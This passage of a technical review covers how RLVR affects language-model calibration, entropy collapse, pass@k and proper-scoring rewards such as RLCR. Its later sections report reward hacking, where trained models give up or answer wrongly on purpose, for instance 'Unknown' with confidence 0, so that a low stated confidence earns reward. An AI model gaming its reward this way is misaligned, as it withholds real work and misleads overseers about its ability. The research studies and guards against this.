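A right-or-wrong reward wouldn't favour calibrated responses even if the model produced some, because a right answer gets a reward of 1 whether its token had a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. Yaldiz and colleagues give a different reason for concluding that RLVR can't calibrate the answer token. They argue that it can only reinforce responses that the model samples, and nearly all of these have the same confidence. This lack of variety would be the main obstacle only if the reward also scored the token's probability.

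After GRPO training, the ECE fell in all 12 combinations of model and test. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, it fell from 0.299 to 0.244. As in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, most of this improvement came from better accuracy, which rose from 67% to 74%. Supervised training reduced the ECE to 0.074, but the supervised models answered without reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the log loss from that of leaving out the reasoning.

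Probabilities this close to 1 can still contain some information. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Their baseline measure of confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the model's final answer. The model was right 63% of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of this measure was 0.36, about what constant 99% confidence would give.

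Yet this baseline ranked answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72. Separate classifiers trained to recognise the model's right answers reached at most 0.66. The difference between 0.999 and 0.98 can therefore help rank answers even when neither number is a believable probability of being right. On six other datasets, however, the AUC averaged only 0.60 and the ECE 0.42. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated confidence to the model's tendency to commit to an answer while it reasons.

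### How RLVR narrows the chains

On the river questions, RLVR shifts probability towards the chains that conclude A, just as it shifts probability towards A when the model answers immediately. The table shows the result if training continues until 99% of chains conclude A.

| River questions | Answer-token probability when the model answers A | Answer frequency of A | How often A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
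| Immediate answer, before RLVR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% |
| Reasoning, before RLVR | 0.99 | 0.70 | 70% |
| Reasoning, after RLVR | 0.99 | 0.98 | 70% |

Before RLVR, repeated sampling would have revealed the model's uncertainty. Afterwards it mostly doesn't, although the answer-token probability hasn't changed.

Average token entropy is a poor guide to how much a model's answers have narrowed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also measures answer-level entropy, which is calculated from the share of samples that end in each distinct answer. For one trained model on one set of maths problems, the token entropy was 0.065 and the answer entropy was 4.88. If these figures use natural logarithms, 4.88 is the entropy of an even split between about 130 answers. Tokens were nearly certain on average, but a long response contains many of them, so small chances of a different token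 can add up to different answers.

Token entropy and answer entropy can also move in opposite directions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that some RLVR models had higher average token entropy than the models they started from, but lower entropy over final answers. When sampled repeatedly, such a model varies its wording or method more but gives the same answer more often.

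Much of the narrowing seems to happen at the start of the reasoning. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined a public GRPO run on 135 arithmetic problems with many valid solutions, drawing 320 samples per problem. Between training steps 25 and 450, the entropy of the model's opening choice fell from 2.225 to 0.081. The model also became worse at predicting valid solutions that it hadn't written. Per token, this decline was about eleven times as large at the start of a solution as in the steps that carried it out.

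### Entropy collapse and calibration

To study calibration, Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them had narrowed.

The researchers then varied the entropy bonus. A negative bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, made overconfidence worse, and positive bonuses reduced it. Ranking the four settings by overconfidence gave the same order as ranking them by entropy collapse. Because the researchers changed the bonus themselves, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across finished models would be. It is less clear how much information about correctness the model lost. A smaller gap between correct and incorrect responses can rank them equally well if the spread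 within each group also shrinks, and a response's average token probability mostly reflects its wording.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, measured calibration from answer frequency instead. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on maths, then asked each model every TruthfulQA question ten times and used the share of samples giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. The table shows the results with GRPO. The accuracies are for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the MATH accuracies count a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right.

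| Training | MATH accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE on TruthfulQA, 3B | ECE on TruthfulQA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.210 | 0.145 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| GRPO, CARE penalty | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.132 | 0.086 |

The KL penalty, with β = 0.04, kept calibration close to the base model's but halved the improvement on MATH. CARE replaces π_ref in the penalty with a mixture of 80% of the current policy and 20% of the reference model. The log-ratio for a token then can't exceed log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, however low the token's probability under the reference model. This limits the penalty for adopting new reasoning, but the policy is still penalised heavily for abandoning tokens that had high probability under the reference model. Two other training algorithms gave similar results.

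Li and colleagues attribute the higher expected calibration error (ECE) without a penalty to overconfidence, and token entropy did fall almost to zero in that run. But accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 0.139, while the ECE rose by 0.108. The drop in accuracy could therefore have caused the whole rise in ECE, even if the model's confidence had not changed.

Another of their experiments shows that calibration can also worsen through underconfidence. A model trained only on its correct responses became overconfident, with an ECE of 0.19. A model trained only on its incorrect responses became uncertain even when it was right, with a higher ECE of 0.242. Entropy collapse is therefore one way RLVR can damage calibration, but preventing it won't always be enough to keep a model calibrated.

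### Does RLVR sharpen the base model or extend it?

More agreement between samples is a problem on the river questions because no chain contains new information about rivers. On a maths problem, some chains are better than others, so higher confidence may be justified if the model mostly produces the good ones.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained small models to compute the parity of a string of bits, using examples of which a quarter wrote out the calculation and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token training, the models wrote out the calculation in a quarter of their samples, as in the training data. Those answers were correct, and the rest were guesses that were right half the time, so overall accuracy was 62.5%. With greedy decoding, the models always guessed.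 After a short period of reinforcement learning, the models usually wrote out the calculation and their accuracy rose to 100%. The probability they gave their answers also rose close to 1, in line with that accuracy.

In this case, reinforcement learning only amplified a method the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether it ever does more in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is right. Across several model families and tests in maths, code and visual reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a maths and science test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at k = 128.

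Changes in accuracy on individual problems explain this reversal. After RLVR, more problems had an accuracy near 1, but more also had an accuracy of exactly 0. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to about 48%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%. Sampling answers to the second problem repeatedly would now almost never produce the right one.

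Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for most of those problems. They also raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved the RLVR model's pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the difference.

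Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on individual questions, allowing up to thousands of attempts at each. After training, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before, but failed 175 it had previously solved. On some tasks, training mainly made success more reliable. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, for example, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

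Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If one of eight samples is right, the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise the score, but it can narrow the model's range of solutions and lower the score on other problems. In their runs, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

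When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling. However, the training presumably worked by making wrong responses less likely, which also tends to preserve variety, so the improvement may come as much from a wider search as from new skills.

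*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model that improves at individual steps can combine them into solutions the base model never produced. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. At 90% per step, the chance is 12%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says that standard RLVR learns nothing from problems the model never solves, and proposes a curriculum to overcome this.

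The disagreement is partly about words. A softmax gives every possible chain some probability, so a rise from one in a million to 12% could count as either sharpening or extension. But sharpening in the narrow sense, which means raising all the base model's probabilities to the same power, doesn't explain the results well. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling whole responses from the base model with probabilities raised to the fourth power brought no gain over greedy decoding. The sampler also left more responses without a final answer, so it may not be a perfect test.

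The base model then wrote the response, but wherever the two models' top choices of token differed, the RLVR model's choice was used. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. RLVR had changed how the tokens ranked by probability at a few important points, and adjusting the temperature can't undo that because it doesn't change the ranking.

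### Stated confidence after reasoning

Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated, even while it makes the answer-token probability useless as a forecast. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. Each model answered a question, considered how sure it was and chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 72% and 73%, so better answers can't explain the difference.

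The calibration of the reasoning models' stated confidence improved steadily as their chains went on, whereas *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* found the opposite for token probabilities. The two results are compatible because once a chain has settled on A, the next token is almost certain to be A, but stated confidence can still reflect that the chain considered B, went back and found only weak grounds for rejecting it. When Yoon and colleagues removed this exploring and backtracking from the chains, calibration became significantly worse. Non-reasoning models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

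This suggests that the benefit comes from the style of reasoning, which a model can acquire without reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen learned it by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were much better calibrated on tests where they were more accurate, so their stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions. When Damani and colleagues asked their HotpotQA model to state its confidence after ordinary RLVR, the ECE was 0.37 and the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, compared with an AUC of 0.72 from the same model's answer tokens.

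## Rewarding stated confidence with proper scoring rules

Ordinary RLVR doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated number. Scoring that number with a proper scoring rule during training can make it a good forecast, but developers have to combine the rule carefully with the reward for right answers.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep stating falsehoods confidently largely because of how people grade them. If a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case against accuracy as a headline measure in *Evaluating large language models for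 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Charging for errors changes the best choice. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs t, and declining earns 0. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected reward of

p − t(1 − p)

This is positive when p(1 + t) is greater than t, so the model should answer only if

p > t/(1 + t)

The threshold is 0.5 if the penalty for an error is 1, 0.75 if it is 3, and 0.9 if it is 9. On the river questions, where the best answer is right 70% of the time, the model should answer if the penalty is 1 and decline if it is 3. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, because otherwise the instructions don't specify how cautious the model should be.

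Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In September 2026, this share was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest share that Artificial Analysis lists, at 4%.

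A decision to answer shows only that p is above the threshold, not how far above. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error, which gives a threshold of 0.5. They then told the model never to decline and measured its stated confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only a little better than the 0.37 after ordinary RLVR.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

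Damani and colleagues' own method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). After reasoning, the model writes an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

y − (q − y)²

This reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual right-or-wrong reward. If the model states confidence q, it receives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 0.9, for example, it receives 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

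For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The best confidence to state is therefore the true probability, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On the river questions, answering A with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average. Answering A with complete confidence earns 0.40, and answering B with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09.

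The incentive to answer correctly is weaker on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.18. A right-or-wrong reward would add 0.10 in both cases.

RLCR is also closely related to penalties for guessing. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build rewards for stated confidence by combining these penalties over many thresholds. Suppose a model that states confidence q is graded at every threshold u between 0 and 1, and counts as declining whenever u is above q. At each threshold, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses u/(1 − u) points, and declining earns 0. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − u), a right answer earns a total of 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)². A wrong answer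 loses 2u at each threshold below q, for a total loss of q². These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so stating a confidence of 0.7 amounts to choosing to answer at every threshold below 0.7 and to decline at every threshold above it.

### Why log loss can favour a wrong answer

Log loss is also strictly proper, but it can't simply replace the Brier penalty. A right answer would earn 1 + log q and a wrong one log(1 − q). The best q is still p, and the expected reward for stating it is

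p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of a split between p and 1 − p. If the best available answer has p = 0.5, this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns exactly 0. The model therefore gets a higher reward for writing nonsense and saying so than for trying to answer.

The table shows the expected reward when the model states its true chance of being right. Under every reward function in the table, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model states 0% confidence. A negative entry therefore means that the model would score higher by giving up and submitting such an answer.

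| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong | RLCR | Correctness plus log score | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With the log score, giving up earns more reward on average whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, because the penalty for being right with low confidence is very large. At a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer earns −3.6 and a wrong one −0.01, so a model that states such a low confidence does better if its answer is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper rule can replace the Brier penalty if the reward for a right answer is large enough. The log score is unbounded, so no finite reward is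 large enough if the model may state any confidence between 0 and 1.

They tested this with a game in which Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. After training with RLCR, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. After training with the log score, it answered −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero.

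The prompt described how to avoid answering, which made that strategy easy to find. When Damani and colleagues used the log score on HotpotQA without such a hint, the model kept answering, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

### RLCR on factual and mathematical questions

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with two ways of adding a confidence score to the RLVR model after training. One was a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on graded responses to predict whether an answer was right. The other was a probe, a linear formula applied to the RLVR model's internal state. The table also gives averages over six datasets the models hadn't trained on.

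| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR with probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

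RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. It also did better than a classifier that required a second large model. However, its stated confidence was only moderately informative about which answers were right. Its average Brier penalty on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.62.

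The reward accounted for most of the improvement, although the RLCR model was also asked to analyse its uncertainty, which the RLVR model normally didn't do. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instructions, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09.

RLCR's advantage over classifiers was smaller in maths. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, RLCR and RLVR both solved about 73% of the test problems, and RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, but it ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR reached 0.78 only when the model first imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. That version's accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, partly because it often wrote an arbitrary number instead of the answer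 it had found. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Results also varied between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct to 0.09, compared with 0.38 after RLVR. For Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after RLVR, a reduction of only about a third.

Calibration on any single unfamiliar dataset can also be a coincidence. The RLVR model stated confidences of 85% to 100% on everything, which made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the methods were right about 90% of the time. A more demanding test is whether the confidences a model states for different answers to the same question add up to no more than 1, as they should if only one answer can be right. For RLCR, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

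### Scoring only the confidence

A reward that consists only of a proper score gives the model no incentive to answer correctly. Under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with probability p of being correct has a best expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is 0 whether the answer is certainly wrong or certainly right. When Damani and colleagues trained their RLVR model further on this reward, applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

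*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with log loss by separating the answer from the confidence. The model first answers the question, then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed text and rewards only the confidence, so the model can't raise its reward by making the answer worse. The reward is the log score, with confidences kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that it stays finite.

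Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A trained probe had a slightly lower ECE of 0.019 but a lower AUC of 0.82. Agreement between repeated samples, which needs no training, gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUC of 0.82.

The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 0.29, although the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. On TriviaQA itself, other models ended with higher ECEs, such as 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B.

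Damani and colleagues tested a similar design with the Brier penalty, rewarding only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. Their comparison can't settle this, because the RLCR model started from the base model, while the other started from a model that had already gone through RLVR.

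### Confidence reward hacking

Tan and colleagues call answering incorrectly on purpose, so that a low stated confidence will be accurate, "confidence reward hacking". To find out when it happens, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with a range of rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on some of the test questions. The modified HotpotQA questions have two source passages removed at random, and BigMath and DeepMath are collections of maths problems.

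| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 times the log score | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |
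| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |

When the Brier penalty is doubled, giving up has a higher expected reward than trying only on questions where the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Accordingly, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions fell by about a sixth on the easy ones and by more than half on the hard ones. Late in training, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that this selective giving up could be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may rise during training even while the model gives up on some questions.

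Models don't always give up when they have an incentive to. On hard BigMath problems, doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy, even though the model solved only about a third of them. Damani and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they used the log score on HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training can reinforce giving up only if the model already gives up in some samples, so the outcome may depend on how often it declines to answer or writes nonsense at the start of training.

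Tan and colleagues prove which rewards remove the incentive. The reward must be proper. It must not fall with confidence when the answer is right, or rise with confidence when the answer is wrong. At the lowest allowed confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets these conditions, but doubling its Brier penalty would violate the last one, because at a confidence of 0 a right answer would earn −1 and a wrong one 0.

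The log score can meet them if its weight is small enough and the model can't state extremely low confidences. With a weight of 1/log 202 (about 0.19), right and wrong answers get the same reward at a confidence of 1/203, so 1/203 can serve as the floor. Even without a floor, giving up would earn more reward than trying only when the best answer had less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. The table shows no sign of hacking with this weight.

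But removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One of their other rewards gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It meets all the conditions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%.

Rewards that meet the conditions can also differ in how they penalise errors in confidence. RLCR penalises the model by (q − p)², whether it overstates or understates its chances. Tan and colleagues designed other proper rewards that penalise overstatement less or more heavily. The best report is q = p under all of them, but models trained with a lighter penalty for overstatement generally ended up more overconfident. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so the size of the penalty for missing it affects the result.

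### A forecast written by a policy

A stated confidence of 0.7 is itself a piece of text, and the model chooses its tokens with certain probabilities. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and the model writes each possible confidence c with probability π(c). Under RLCR the expected reward is

Σ π(c) · [p² − (c − p)²]

As with any expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the best option. If p is 0.7, it writes "0.7" every time. A policy that wrote 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half would also state 0.7 on average, but it would earn 0.04 less reward per question on average.

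The stated number is therefore a forecast, while the probability of the tokens that write it is part of a policy. That token probability should be 1 whether the number is 0.7 or 0.2, so it doesn't measure the chance that the answer is right or how firmly the evidence supports 0.7 rather than 0.6.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, prove the same result for a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Their model writes its confidence as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. Instead of sampling one value, training takes the probability π_i of every value i and computes the loss

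Σ π_i · (y − i/100)²

They show that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to the true chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 66.7%, the best model puts all its probability on "67". The loss scores each confidence value separately, then averages the scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. Scoring the distribution itself as a forecast would have a different optimum.

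Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA with this loss. ECE on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, so a given amount of training with a proper loss may not reach the optimum.

Some evidence suggests that trained models settle near one number. Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model repeat its analysis several times for the same answer, and the stated confidences usually differed little. Averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly, which also indicates that they were close together, because the Brier penalty of an average is lower than the average penalty by exactly the variance of the numbers.

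During training, the numbers need some variety, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Even with that variety, its usual division by the group's standard deviation can spoil the result. Suppose all the responses to a river question answer A, with confidences close to some value q. When A is right, a slightly higher confidence raises the reward at a rate of 2(1 − q), and when A is wrong it lowers the reward at a rate of 2q. Averaged over the questions, the push on the confidence is

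0.7 · 2(1 − q) − 0.3 · 2q = 2(0.7 − q)

which is zero at q = 0.7, as it should be. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong, whatever q is. Since the upward push occurs on 70% of the questions, the confidence keeps rising towards 1. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both leave out this division.

RLCR doesn't turn the probability of the answer into a forecast either. Suppose the model answers A with probability a, and always states the true chance that its answer is right. On the river questions, its expected reward is 0.49a + 0.09(1 − a), which rises with a at a rate of 0.4. A right-or-wrong reward gives the same rate. The two rates match for any question with two possible answers because p² − (1 − p)² equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance that A is right. A fully trained model would therefore write "A" and then "0.7", each with probability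 1, and be right 70% of the time.

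## Rewards that make the output distribution a forecast again

RLCR turns the confidence a model states into a forecast, but it still pushes the probability of the answer towards 1. Other rewards can make the answer's probability itself the forecast. They depend on the probability the model gave the sampled answer, and a correct answer receives a smaller reward if that probability was already high. Training still samples answers and reinforces those with high rewards, so reinforcement learning can preserve a forecast if the reward is suitable.

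### Two rewards that lead to proper scores

Suppose exactly one answer to each question is right. Let c_a be 1 if answer a is right and 0 otherwise, and let π(a) be the model's probability for it. A policy-gradient method samples an answer and moves the weights in the direction of ∇log π(a), multiplied by the reward. If the reward is c_a − π(a), and training treats it as a fixed number, the average step is

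Σ π(a) · (c_a − π(a)) · ∇log π(a) = Σ (c_a − π(a)) · ∇π(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (π(a) − c_a)²

The first equality holds because π(a) · ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a). The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so training lowers half that score. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and credits the observation to Anthony Maio, who used the reward in a small open model.

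If the reward is c_a/π(a), again treated as a fixed number, the average step is

Σ π(a) · (c_a/π(a)) · ∇log π(a) = ∇log π(right answer)

This is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which pretraining also follows. The table shows the average reward for each answer to the river questions, where A is right 70% of the time.

| Probability on A | A, reward c − π | B, reward c − π | A, reward c/π | B, reward c/π |
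|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 3.00 |

When A's probability is below 0.7, A receives more reward than B and its probability rises, and when it is above 0.7, B receives more and A's probability falls. Under both rewards, the probabilities therefore settle at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

Training must treat the reward as fixed. If it also differentiated the π(a) inside the first reward, it would maximise the average reward, which is highest when A has a probability of 0.6. The second reward averages 1 for every policy that gives both answers some probability, so with full differentiation its average gradient would be zero. This also means that a rising reward curve doesn't indicate progress here.

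GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would undo both rewards. With two possible answers, a group containing both has only two reward values, and the right answer has the higher one. GRPO's advantages are therefore the same as with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and A's probability goes to 1.

*GFT* (2026) uses the second identity in reverse to describe supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the variance of this reward grows without limit as the right answer's probability approaches zero. At a probability of 0.001, for example, the model would receive a reward of 1,000 once in 1,000 samples on average, and zero otherwise.

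*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced dynamic fine-tuning, which removes the problem by multiplying the supervised loss by π. For a one-token answer, this gives the gradient of the linear score, π(right answer). On the river questions, dynamic fine-tuning would push the probability of A to 1, while reinforcement learning with either reward above would leave it at 0.7.

### Decision models

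The first reward is easiest to use when the possible answers are listed in advance, because the model can then give each one a probability directly. Typed decision models do this by reading a text, a question and a set of options, then returning a probability for each option without generating text. TypeSafe introduced the format with its model Jev and calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" (RLCD), but it hasn't published the details.

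In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested the reward c − π on a decision model with 1.4 billion parameters. After 200 steps of supervised training, the model sampled 32 answers per question and learned from their rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation. On about 10,000 test decisions, its accuracy was 71.7% and its ECE was 0.076, compared with 72.0% and 0.093 for a version trained throughout on log loss plus the Brier score. Its ECE was lower in all three pairs of runs.

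Both versions have the same ideal forecast, so the difference reflects how close training brought each one to it. Fitting a temperature on separate labelled questions had a much larger effect, reducing the supervised model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.026. The version trained by reinforcement learning was somewhat worse at recognising questions whose key evidence was missing. It answered 21.6% of them confidently, compared with 17.5% for the supervised version.

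Antunes and colleagues decided against reinforcement learning for their decision model. They argue that it is the right tool when only the outcome of the chosen action is known. For instance, an office that sends a letter to one department learns whether that department was the right one but, if it wasn't, doesn't learn which one was. When the right answer is known, directly applying a scoring rule leads to the same optimum without sampling noise.

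Their model still needed correction after training. On multiple-choice decisions in synthetic data, its ECE was 0.188, and fitting a temperature lowered it to 0.033. A later version, which sorted legal documents into 28 types, had an ECE of 0.011. Another AI model labelled the test documents, so this figure measures calibration against that model's judgements.

The open model Laya uses a different form of RLCD that doesn't sample answers. It adds random noise to the logits, scores each noisy forecast with proper rules, and moves the logits towards the noisy versions that scored well. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) compared this form of RLCD with ordinary log loss on biomedical questions, using the same data and training schedule. RLCD's accuracy was 2.5 to 3.0 points lower. After temperature scaling, every method had an ECE between 0.036 and 0.044, and none was clearly best.

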